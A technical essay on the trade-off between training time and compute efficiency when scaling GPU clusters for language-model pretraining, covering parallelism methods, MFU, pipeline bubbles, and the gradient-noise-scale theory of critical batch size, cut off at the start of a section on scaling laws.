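# Training time against compute efficiency when adding GPUs to large-model pretraining

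## How adding GPUs shortens a training run, and where efficiency is lost

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict how each passage continues. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 would take about 288 years on a single V100, an older NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). Developers therefore divide each run among many GPUs, and the number they use has grown fast. The original Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, trained for 12 hours on 8 GPUs in 2017. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, trained for about two months on around 16,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

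Ideally, twice as many GPUs would finish the same run in half the time, using the same total GPU-hours. Real clusters fall short of this, and the shortfall tends to widen as they grow. Part of the loss comes from GPUs sitting idle while they wait for data from other GPUs. The rest is harder to spot because the GPUs stay busy. Larger clusters lead developers to use larger batches of text per update, and past some batch size, training an equally good model takes more text.

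### What a training run computes

A language model has N parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and a training run uses D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers judge a pretraining run mostly by its average loss on text held out from training, so two runs count as equally good here if they reach the same held-out loss.

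Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the GPUs compute the gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. The batch size B is the number of tokens, across all GPUs, whose gradients are averaged for one update, so a run over D tokens takes S = D / B steps.

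Training steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Within a step, many GPUs can work on different documents at once, because the gradient from one document does not depend on the gradient from another. More GPUs can therefore make each step shorter, or process a larger batch in the same time so that the run needs fewer steps.

The amount of arithmetic follows from a simple count, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, sets out in an appendix. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it computes derivatives both for the parameters and for the intermediate values that flow between layers. That makes 6 FLOP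 per parameter per token, and for the whole run

compute ≈ 6ND

The count leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention's share of the arithmetic varies between runs. In the pretraining run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention's core arithmetic was about 2% of the total, because the model attended only within single documents. The formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes an attention term, which makes up 22% of the arithmetic for a 32-layer model reading 8,192 tokens at a time. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the factor and uses 6. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

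### Two formulas for the duration

One way to get the length of a run is to count its steps:

duration = S × time per step

Another is to divide the arithmetic by the speed at which the cluster does it:

duration = 6ND / (G × P × MFU)

Here G is the number of GPUs and P is the peak speed of one GPU. MFU, model FLOP utilization, is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. Since D = B × S, the formulas agree if each step takes 6NB / (G × P × MFU). *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives an example with 13 billion parameters and a batch of 3 million tokens. On 4,096 of Google's TPU chips at 40% MFU, a step takes about 0.3 seconds.

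MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. Many runs save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and computing them again in the backward pass. This repeated work keeps the GPU busy but does not raise MFU. The duration formula of Narayanan and colleagues has an 8 where the one above has a 6 because their runs did a second forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. They measured 140 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) on each A100 GPU, 45% of its peak of 312. The model required only six eighths of that work, so the MFU was about 34%. Both formulas give 34 days for GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs, theirs using the 45% figure and the one above using the 34% figure.

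MFU also depends on the chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an MFU of 38 to 43% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained on H100 GPUs, which have a peak of 989 TFLOP/s according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only 21%, but on B300 GPUs with a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Each B300 therefore did about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work, compared with 380 to 430 for each of Meta's H100s. So although MFU is a good guide to how well a developer uses a given chip, it is a poor guide to how fast the run goes.

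The step formula shows that adding GPUs cannot shorten a run indefinitely, a limit the arithmetic formula leaves out. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, works out an extreme case in which a 70-billion-parameter model trains on the same 10 trillion tokens about 214 times. At the batch size Min projects, the run takes about 340 million steps of 2.1 seconds each, or 22.6 years, on just 6,144 H100s. Min extrapolated these figures from models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and offers them only as an illustration. A laboratory with 100,000 GPUs could not simply use them all on such a run. It would have to make the steps faster or reduce their number.

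### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. A GPU whose share does not fit in memory splits it into microbatches and adds up the gradients as it goes. Before each update, the GPUs average their gradients across all copies in an operation called an all-reduce. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of parameters, not the batch size. Much of this communication adds no time to the step, because GPUs can send the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of earlier layers. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU saves memory by storing only a slice of the parameters and fetching the rest layer by layer, just before it needs them.

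Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs must combine these before the calculation can continue. In the scheme of Narayanan and colleagues, this takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for every microbatch. This communication is difficult to overlap with computation because the next operation needs its result. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where about eight GPUs share very fast links.

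Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. For each microbatch, a stage sends its output to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients back in the backward pass. These messages are small and go only between neighbouring stages. Efficiency is lost mainly because GPUs sit idle. Late stages are idle at the start of a step, until the first microbatch reaches them, and at the end, while the last gradients travel back through the early stages. Early stages are idle in between, until the first gradients come back. With p stages and m microbatches, this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, equals (p − 1) / m of the ideal computing time, so it is negligible when m is much larger than p. Narayanan and colleagues also shortened the bubble by giving each GPU several separate blocks of layers, which proportionally increased the number of messages.

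Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It places a layer's experts, which are alternative sub-networks, on different GPUs. A small routing network picks a few experts for each token, and the token's intermediate values travel to the GPUs that hold those experts and back. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes this as one all-to-all exchange before every expert layer and another after it.

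Large runs combine several of these methods, and the number of GPUs is the product of their degrees. In Epoch AI's example, Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, or 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) advises starting with data parallelism and adding tensor and pipeline parallelism only when memory runs out. Narayanan and colleagues similarly recommend splitting the model only as far as needed to fit it in memory, then using data parallelism to add more GPUs. Meta did this when it expanded Llama 3 training from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, keeping the tensor and pipeline degrees at 8 and 16 and doubling the number of data-parallel groups from 64 to 128. Clusters therefore grow mainly through data parallelism, and each new copy of the model needs its own share of the text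 in the batch.

### A run with 70 billion parameters

Training a model with N = 70 billion parameters on D = 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. If each GPU delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, 1,024 GPUs would finish in 16.6 days. Eight times as many, 8,192, would finish in 2.1 days if each GPU maintained that rate.

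With a batch of 4 million tokens, the run takes 350,000 steps on either cluster. The larger cluster must therefore complete each step in an eighth of the time, and each GPU's share of the batch falls from about 3,900 tokens to about 490. The developer could instead raise the batch eightfold along with the cluster. Each GPU would then still process about 3,900 tokens in a four-second step, and the run would take an eighth as many steps.

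| GPUs | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens per GPU per step | Time per step | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 million | 350,000 | 3,900 | 4.1 s | 16.6 days |
| 8,192 | 4 million | 350,000 | 490 | 0.51 s | 2.1 days, if MFU holds |
| 8,192 | 32 million | 43,750 | 3,900 | 4.1 s | 2.1 days, if 1.4 trillion tokens still suffice |

MFU will probably fall at the 4-million-token batch, because the copies of the model exchange gradients of the same size however little text each has processed. When a GPU's share of the batch falls to an eighth, its arithmetic takes an eighth of the time but the exchange takes about as long as before. At some point the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic it overlaps with, and the GPU has to wait. How To Scale Your Model estimates that to avoid this, the tokens per chip must exceed the chip's speed in FLOPs per second divided by its network bandwidth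 in bytes per second. For Google's TPU v5p, the minimum is about 850 tokens under data parallelism alone, with all three axes of the chip's network in use. A share of 3,900 tokens is well above that minimum, but 490 is below it. Adding tensor parallelism lowers the minimum to around 100 for a large model, so 490 may still be enough. The minimum differs for other chips and slower networks.

The pipeline bubble grows as well. Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model runs on a group of 32 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism and 4 pipeline stages, and processes 4,096-token sequences one at a time. On 1,024 GPUs, each of the 32 groups gets about 31 sequences per step, and the bubble adds roughly 10% to the computing time. On 8,192 GPUs, each of the 256 groups gets about 4 sequences, and the bubble adds about 75%. A better schedule would reduce both figures, but the larger cluster would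 still have the larger bubble.

A batch of fixed size can keep only so many GPUs full. Hugging Face describes a 4-million-token batch of 1,024 sequences, trained on GPUs that can each hold two sequences at a time. Each GPU processes four microbatches per step when there are 128 GPUs, but only one when there are 512. A developer with more GPUs than that can leave some unused, enlarge the batch, or give each GPU fewer sequences than it can hold. Min simulated the last option for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, keeping the batch the same size and reducing each microbatch from eight sequences to one. With eight times as many GPUs, the simulated run was only 2.7 times as fast.

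Enlarging the batch avoids these losses, so bigger clusters call for bigger batches. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) draws two conditions for this to work from earlier research on data parallelism. The time per step must stay roughly constant as GPUs and batch size grow together, and the batch must stay small enough that enlarging it still reduces the number of steps proportionally.

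### Idle arithmetic and extra tokens

A cluster that fails the condition on step time loses efficiency because its GPUs sit idle while they wait for the network or for another pipeline stage, which lowers MFU. Meta kept Llama 3's batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the cluster to 16,384 GPUs, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Meta attributed the drop to the smaller share of the batch in each data-parallel group. A less suitable layout can lose far more efficiency. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' comparisons, training a model of GPT-3's size would have taken 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs.

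A batch that is too large also wastes compute. A batch's gradient estimates the gradient over all the text the model might see, and averaging over more tokens makes the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, doubling the batch yields almost the same update for twice the work. Doubling the batch therefore halves the number of steps only up to a limit, beyond which the run needs more tokens in total to reach the same loss (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*). The token overhead is the number of extra tokens divided by the minimum needed to reach that loss. The same effect occurs in image models. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), an image classifier reached its target accuracy after about 64 passes over the data with batches of 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes, which raised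 the computation by 30%.

Token overhead does not show up in MFU, because the formula counts 6N FLOP for every token processed, including tokens that a smaller batch would not have needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the 32-million-token batch in the table needs 30% more tokens, the same penalty as the image classifier's. The run then needs 1.82 trillion tokens and takes 2.7 days, with every GPU still at 40% MFU. Now suppose that the 4-million-token batch needs no extra tokens but that waiting lowers MFU to 31%. That run also takes 2.7 days. Both runs end at the same loss and use about 22,000 GPU-days, compared with 17,000 for the 1,024-GPU run, but an engineer who looked only at MFU would miss the inefficiency in the first.

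*COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of using too large a batch. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on eight H100s with a fixed batch of about 4 million tokens, modelled on Meta's Llama recipes, took 47 minutes to reach a loss of 6.2. The paper's own system, which enlarges the batch during training, took under 2 minutes. A loss of 6.2 comes very early in a run, when large batches are most wasteful, so the thirtyfold saving is unlikely to hold over weeks of training. Against the fastest alternative in each of four test configurations, the system's average saving was between 3.9 and 8.0%.

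Sakip and colleagues choose a configuration by its goodput, which is throughput (the amount of text processed per second) multiplied by statistical efficiency (the progress the model makes per unit of text). *Pollux* (2020) introduced goodput for sharing a cluster among many training jobs. Idle arithmetic units lower throughput and token overhead lowers statistical efficiency, so both reduce goodput.

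The time a run takes to reach a fixed loss also includes both the time GPUs spend waiting and the time they spend processing extra text, but it doesn't separate the two. The MLPerf benchmarks use this kind of target. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to the benchmark's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and in 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times the GPUs made the run 2.7 times as fast, which CoreWeave calls near-linear scaling. The larger cluster therefore used 46% more GPU time to reach the same target.

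## The first theory of the largest useful batch, 2017 to 2018

Researchers first tested very large batches on image classifiers. Most of them used ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million parameters. A standard run made 90 passes over the photographs whatever the batch size, so a larger batch meant proportionally fewer steps. The run took about 450,000 steps with batches of 256 images, 14,000 with batches of 8,192 and fewer than 1,800 with batches of 65,536. (Batch sizes for image models count images, not tokens.)

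In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained ResNet-50 in one hour on 256 GPUs, compared with 29 hours on 8. They raised the batch from 256 to 8,192 images, and the error rate barely changed, from 23.60% to 23.74%. To keep the error low, they multiplied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, by the same factor as the batch. They reasoned that one step on a batch k times as large, with a learning rate k times as high, takes the model to about the same place as k small steps, but only if the gradient hardly changes over those k steps. The gradient changes quickly early in training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data, which is called warmup. Without warmup the error was 24.84%, and with the original learning rate it was 41.67%. Beyond 8,192 images the error rose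 even with both techniques, and beyond 65,536 training diverged.

Other groups soon trained with larger batches by changing the method again. You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, introduced LARS, which gives each layer of the network its own learning rate, based on the size of the layer's weights relative to its gradient. They trained ResNet-50 with batches of about 32,000 images and lost no accuracy. Akiba (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, used the same batch size with different adjustments and reached 74.9% accuracy in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. Jia, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision*, used batches of about 64,000 images and trained in 6.6 minutes on 2,048 GPUs. At that batch size, they report 73.2% accuracy without LARS and 76.2% with it. A drop in accuracy at some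 batch size was therefore weak evidence of a limit on batch size, since a better method could remove the drop.

None of these runs measured how many steps a batch of a given size needs. They all fixed the number of passes at 90 in advance, so they could only show whether the number of steps could fall by the same factor as the batch size grew. A run with 65,536 images per batch that needed 120 passes would have counted as a failure, although it would have taken about a sixth as many steps as a 90-pass run with 8,192.

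### Three stages in every experiment

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) directly measured the fewest steps a model needed at each batch size to reach a chosen error on held-out data. They did this for 35 workloads, each a combination of model, dataset and optimizer, and trained 168,160 models in all. For every batch size, they retuned the learning rate and the other training settings, usually with 100 trials, and kept the fastest successful run.

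The curve had the same shape for every workload. At first, each doubling of the batch halved the number of steps, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. Further doublings saved less and less, and eventually nothing. Depending on the workload, perfect scaling ended between 16 and 8,192 examples, and the largest batch that still saved any steps was between roughly 512 and 65,536. For the language models, an example was a sentence. Sentences in LM1B, a dataset of English news, average about 20 tokens, so 8,192 of them hold only about 160,000 tokens.

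The optimizer made a large difference. When Shallue and colleagues trained a small image network, perfect scaling lasted up to a batch of 16 with plain gradient descent and up to 256 with momentum, which moves the parameters along a running sum of recent gradients. Momentum had no advantage at small batch sizes. The model also mattered. A Transformer could use much larger batches than an LSTM, an older kind of language network, on the same text. The dataset usually mattered less, and its size had no consistent effect. Google Research's *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* reports that Common Crawl, a web text collection 1,000 times the size of LM1B, did not allow larger batches.

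*On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Golmant, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) reports the same three stages but draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its experiments, the last stage began at batches too small to fill the GPUs' memory. An LSTM language model failed to match its small-batch performance once the batch exceeded about 32 sequences, and an image segmentation model did the same beyond about 64 images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6% with 32 images per batch to 70.0% with 32,768. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch helped at moderate sizes, but at 8,192 images accuracy was only 13%, little better than guessing.

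These limits are probably too low. Golmant and colleagues tuned the learning rate at a small batch size and then either kept it or scaled it by a fixed rule, which favours batch sizes close to the one they tuned at. Shallue and colleagues found that no such rule held across their workloads. In some cases the best learning rate, adjusted for momentum, fell as the batch grew. Golmant and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, so their runs with the largest batches took very few steps.

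Their objection about computation is harder to dismiss. Shallue and colleagues counted steps because they cared mainly about training time, so doubling the batch counted as an improvement even if it saved only 10% of the steps and therefore used 80% more computation. Golmant and colleagues counted both steps and computation, and argued that many developers would not accept such an increase in computation. The two groups largely agreed about dataset size. When Golmant and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of the same data, the curves flattened at about the same batch size.

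Neither study offered a low-compute way to find the limit for a new model. Shallue and colleagues could locate it only after tuning many runs at each batch size, which is infeasible for a language model that takes weeks to train once.

### How gradient noise limits the gain from one step

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to predict the largest useful batch size from the gradients of a single run. The theory starts from how much one update can lower the loss.

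Let θ be the model's parameters, and let G be the true gradient, averaged over all the data the model might see. The gradients of individual examples scatter around G with covariance matrix Σ. Averaging the gradients of a batch of B examples gives an estimate of G. If the examples are independent, this estimate equals G on average and has covariance Σ/B, so doubling the batch halves the variance.

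An update moves the parameters by a step size ε along some direction V. For a short step, the new loss is approximately

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

The second term is the fall in loss that the slope alone would give. The third corrects for curvature. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The correction grows with the square of the step size, so a step that is too long overshoots and the loss rises again.

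In training, V is the noisy batch gradient rather than G. Averaged over all the batches that might come up, the loss after the step is

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) is the total noise weighted by the curvature in each direction. On average, the noise leaves the second term unchanged because its errors cancel, but it enlarges the curvature correction, where the errors are squared and so add up. A small batch makes the gradient noisier, so the best step is shorter.

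The best step size is the one at which the derivative of this expression with respect to ε is zero:

ε_best = |G|² / [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B] = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ε_max = |G|²/GᵀHG is the best step for a gradient without noise, and

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

is the gradient noise scale. Putting the best step size back into the expression for the loss gives the largest expected improvement from one update:

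gain = gain_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where gain_max = ½|G|⁴/GᵀHG is the improvement with a noiseless gradient.

When B is much smaller than B_noise, the gain from an update is almost proportional to B, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. An update achieves 9% of the maximum gain when the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, 50% when it equals the noise scale, and 91% when it is ten times the noise scale. Increasing the batch further can add at most 9 percentage points. The progress per example is the gain divided by B, which is proportional to 1/(B + B_noise). It is highest for the smallest batches and has fallen by half when B reaches the noise scale.

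The same formula may explain why Goyal and colleagues' rule worked only up to a certain batch size. For small batches, the best learning rate rises in proportion to B, as their rule requires, but it levels off as B nears the noise scale. A developer who keeps raising the learning rate in proportion to B beyond that point will overshoot.

### Measuring the noise scale during training

The full noise scale is awkward to compute because it contains the Hessian, which has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. McCandlish and colleagues estimated it for one small image classifier by trying many step sizes along gradients from batches of different sizes. For everything else they used a simpler quantity. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel out, leaving

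B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This simple noise scale, B_simple, is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by |G|², the squared length of the true gradient. For a batch of B examples, the expected squared error of the batch gradient is |G|² times B_simple/B. When the batch size equals the simple noise scale, the error is typically as long as the true gradient.

A cluster can measure it almost for free. Noise lengthens a batch gradient, and the expected squared length is

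|G|² + tr(Σ)/B

With measurements at two batch sizes, there are two equations for the two unknowns:

tr(Σ) ≈ (|G_small|² − |G_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

|G|² ≈ (B_big |G_big|² − B_small |G_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

Data parallelism supplies both measurements in every step. Before the all-reduce, each GPU holds the gradient of its own share of the batch, and afterwards it holds the gradient of the whole batch. Suppose the gradient's squared length is 101 for a share of 10,000 tokens and 2 for the full batch of 1 million. The equations then give |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 1 million, so the simple noise scale is 1 million tokens. Measurements from one step are very noisy, so McCandlish and colleagues kept running averages of tr(Σ) and |G|² over many steps and divided the first average by the second.

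The learning rate has to be close to its best value during the measurement, because a badly tuned run can make the useful batch look much larger than it is. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the simple noise scale rose about sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. Their explanation is that a lower learning rate lets the parameters settle closer to a minimum, where the true gradient is smaller but the noise is about the same.

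The name can also cause confusion because *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) had already used "noise scale" for a different quantity, roughly the learning rate times the number of training examples, divided by the batch size. That quantity led to a prediction that the best batch size grows with the dataset. The formula for McCandlish and colleagues' noise scale does not include dataset size, and they saw no dependence on it in their measurements.

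### The trade-off between tokens and steps

So far the theory covers a single update. To extend it to a whole run, we can compare real steps with noiseless ones. A step with a batch of B tokens makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) times as much progress as a noiseless step, so matching one noiseless step takes 1 + B_noise/B real steps. At B tokens each, these steps process B + B_noise tokens.

Now suppose that a run with noiseless gradients would reach the target loss in S_min steps. The noise scale may change along the way, so let B_crit be its average over those steps. With a fixed batch size, adding up the steps and the tokens gives

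S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

D = B × S = S_min (B + B_crit)

As the batch becomes very large, S approaches S_min. As it becomes very small, D approaches S_min × B_crit, which is the minimum number of tokens, D_min. So B_crit = D_min/S_min, the critical batch size, and the second equation becomes

D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying the results removes the batch size altogether:

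(S/S_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1

On this trade-off curve, a run can approach the minimum number of tokens or the minimum number of steps, but not both. At the critical batch size, it needs exactly twice the minimum of each. The last column of the table assumes that the number of GPUs grows in proportion to the batch and that a step takes the same time at every batch size.

| B / B_crit | Tokens (D / D_min) | Steps (S / S_min) | Duration compared with B = B_crit |
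|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Doubling a small batch shortens training considerably and uses few extra tokens. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 times the critical batch size makes the run 1.8 times shorter for 9% more tokens. An increase from 1 to 4 times the critical size makes the run only 1.6 times shorter, and requires 2.5 times the tokens and four times the GPUs. A developer already at the critical batch size can't halve the duration by enlarging the batch, because the run takes 2 S_min steps at that size and even an infinite batch would need S_min.

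Training therefore needs extra tokens well below the critical batch size, which is not a hard limit. At the critical batch size the token overhead is 100%, more than most developers would accept for a long run. Some later papers instead define the critical batch size as the batch size at which the overhead is 20%. On this curve that is one fifth of B_crit, so two papers can report values that differ fivefold for the same curve.

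For the 70-billion-parameter run described earlier, the curve gives the speedup from using the larger cluster to raise the batch from 4 million to 32 million tokens. If B_crit were 16 million, the number of tokens needed would rise from 1.25 to 3 times the minimum. Eight times as many GPUs would then finish only 3.3 times sooner, even if communication between GPUs took no extra time. If B_crit were 100 million, the number of tokens needed would rise by 27% and the run would finish 6.3 times sooner. The choice of cluster therefore depends heavily on knowing B_crit to better than a factor of ten.

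### Tests from handwritten digits to Dota 2

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, two models that learn to reproduce images, a language model, and agents that play Atari games and the video game Dota 2. For most tasks they trained at a range of batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They then chose several performance targets, found the run that reached each target fastest at each batch size, and fitted the trade-off curve to the results. The fit gave D_min and S_min, and so the critical batch size, without measuring gradient noise. They could then compare this critical batch size with the simple noise scale from a single well-tuned run.

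The trade-off curve fitted most of the tasks well. The table shows some of the critical batch sizes together with the simple noise scale, which was supposed to predict them.

| Task | Unit | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, average | Simple noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | images | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
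| ImageNet | images | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Reproducing house numbers (autoencoder) | images | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Language model (Billion Word) | tokens | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player a side | game frames | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

McCandlish and colleagues report critical batch sizes ranging from 20 to over 10 million. The upper end is less certain than the rest because they lacked the resources to measure the curve for Dota 2 with five players a side. For that task, they took the batch size used by the team that trained the agents as a lower bound.

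Over such a range, even a rough predictor is useful, and McCandlish and colleagues claim agreement only to an order of magnitude. The simple noise scale was eight times too high for the house-number classifier and twenty times too low for the autoencoder, and they had no explanation for the pattern. A developer could have used it to learn that Dota 2 agents can use far larger batches than a digit classifier, but not to decide whether to buy 1,000 GPUs or 8,000. For the house-number classifier, the full noise scale was closer to the critical batch size than the simple one, which suggests that part of the simple scale's error comes from ignoring curvature.

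The language model gave one of the closest matches, but this is a single result from a small one-layer LSTM that read 20 tokens at a time. Its average critical batch size was 100,000 tokens, far below what developers use today. For example, Meta's 16-million-token batch for Llama 3 is 160 times as large.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size grew during training in every task where they measured it, typically by a factor of ten or more. For the language model, it rose from 700 tokens early in training to an average of 100,000. On ImageNet, the simple noise scale rose from 2,000 to 100,000 images in the main phase of training, and rose again when the learning rate dropped near the end. According to the theory, this happens because the true gradient shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum, while the variation between examples' gradients stays about the same, so the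 ratio of noise to signal rises. A batch size that wastes compute early in training can therefore be efficient later, which is one reason to enlarge the batch as training proceeds.

The noise scale may depend more on a model's loss than on its size. McCandlish and colleagues compared LSTMs of three sizes and found roughly equal noise scales whenever the losses were equal. The largest model ended with a higher noise scale because it reached a lower loss. This evidence is thin, and Shallue and colleagues had found that narrower Transformers could use larger batches than wider ones to reach the same error. But if the largest useful batch depends mainly on the loss, better models will be able to use larger batches. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *How AI training scales* (2018), concluded that larger batches would probably become useful, since harder tasks tend to have noisier gradients.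 This would remove one possible obstacle to the growth of AI systems.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

The theory consists of two separate claims. The first is that tokens and steps follow the trade-off curve, which a developer can check by training at several batch sizes. The second is that the noise scale predicts where a given batch size lies on that curve. The second claim needs stronger assumptions, but if it holds, developers would not need to do all those training runs.

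Some of the assumptions probably do little harm. The derivation stops at second-order terms, but McCandlish and colleagues expected this to matter less than other errors because single updates are small. The derivation also uses training loss, whereas developers care about held-out loss, but the choice between them made a negligible difference in most of the experiments. Shallue and colleagues likewise found no sign that larger batches necessarily make models worse on new data, once they had tuned the settings and allowed enough training.

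A more serious problem is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, which moves the parameters directly along the batch gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradients. This changes both the length and the direction of the step. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) cites theoretical work by Malladi and colleagues (2022) in which the best learning rate for Adam follows a different rule from the one for plain gradient descent, and concludes that the noise scale may not be a valid stand-in for the critical batch size when a developer uses Adam. McCandlish and colleagues also found in their experiments that the best learning rate for Adam rose more slowly than the batch size, as a power between 0.5 and 1.

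The choice between Adam and plain gradient descent can change the largest useful batch. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compares the two on language models trained on a fixed number of tokens. Larger batches improved the result up to a point with Adam, but did not help with plain gradient descent, where the critical batch size was close to 1. The simple noise scale has no term for the optimizer, so switching from plain gradient descent to Adam during training would leave the measured value unchanged at that moment, although the useful batch might be hundreds of times larger. McCandlish and colleagues tried rescaling the gradients as Adam does before measuring the noise, with mixed results.

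The simple noise scale also requires the loss to curve equally in every direction, which McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In real networks the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, and the parameters tend to oscillate across the steep ones. They saw this in their LSTM. Once training had settled down, its average update was about twice as long as the one that would have lowered the loss most. Under the second-order formula for the gain from one update, a step of twice the best length makes no progress, yet the model was still learning. So the formula cannot be literally right, even though the relative speeds of different batch sizes followed the curve derived from it.

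In later direct measurements on the OLMo language models, the simple noise scale was too low by orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites these measurements and calls the scale a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator.

The trade-off curve may not hold under the learning-rate schedules used for large language models. McCandlish and colleagues mostly kept the learning rate constant and chose the best value for each batch size, but developers can rarely tune these schedules for several batch sizes. In one common schedule, warmup-stable-decay, the learning rate rises at the start, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the original curve does not fit such runs, and derived a replacement. On the original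 curve, the smallest batch always needs the fewest tokens, whereas on the replacement, a batch below a certain minimum cannot reach the target loss, and the number of tokens is lowest at a batch size above that minimum.

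## Batch sizes set from the loss, 2020 to 2023

McCandlish and colleagues had tested their theory on only one language model, a small LSTM. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended it to Transformers. They trained Transformers of two sizes at a range of batch sizes, and for many values of the loss they fitted the trade-off curve to the steps and tokens that the runs had needed. At any given loss the two models had about the same critical batch size, and it grew as the loss fell:

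B_crit ≈ B* / L^(1/α), with B* ≈ 200 million tokens and α ≈ 0.21

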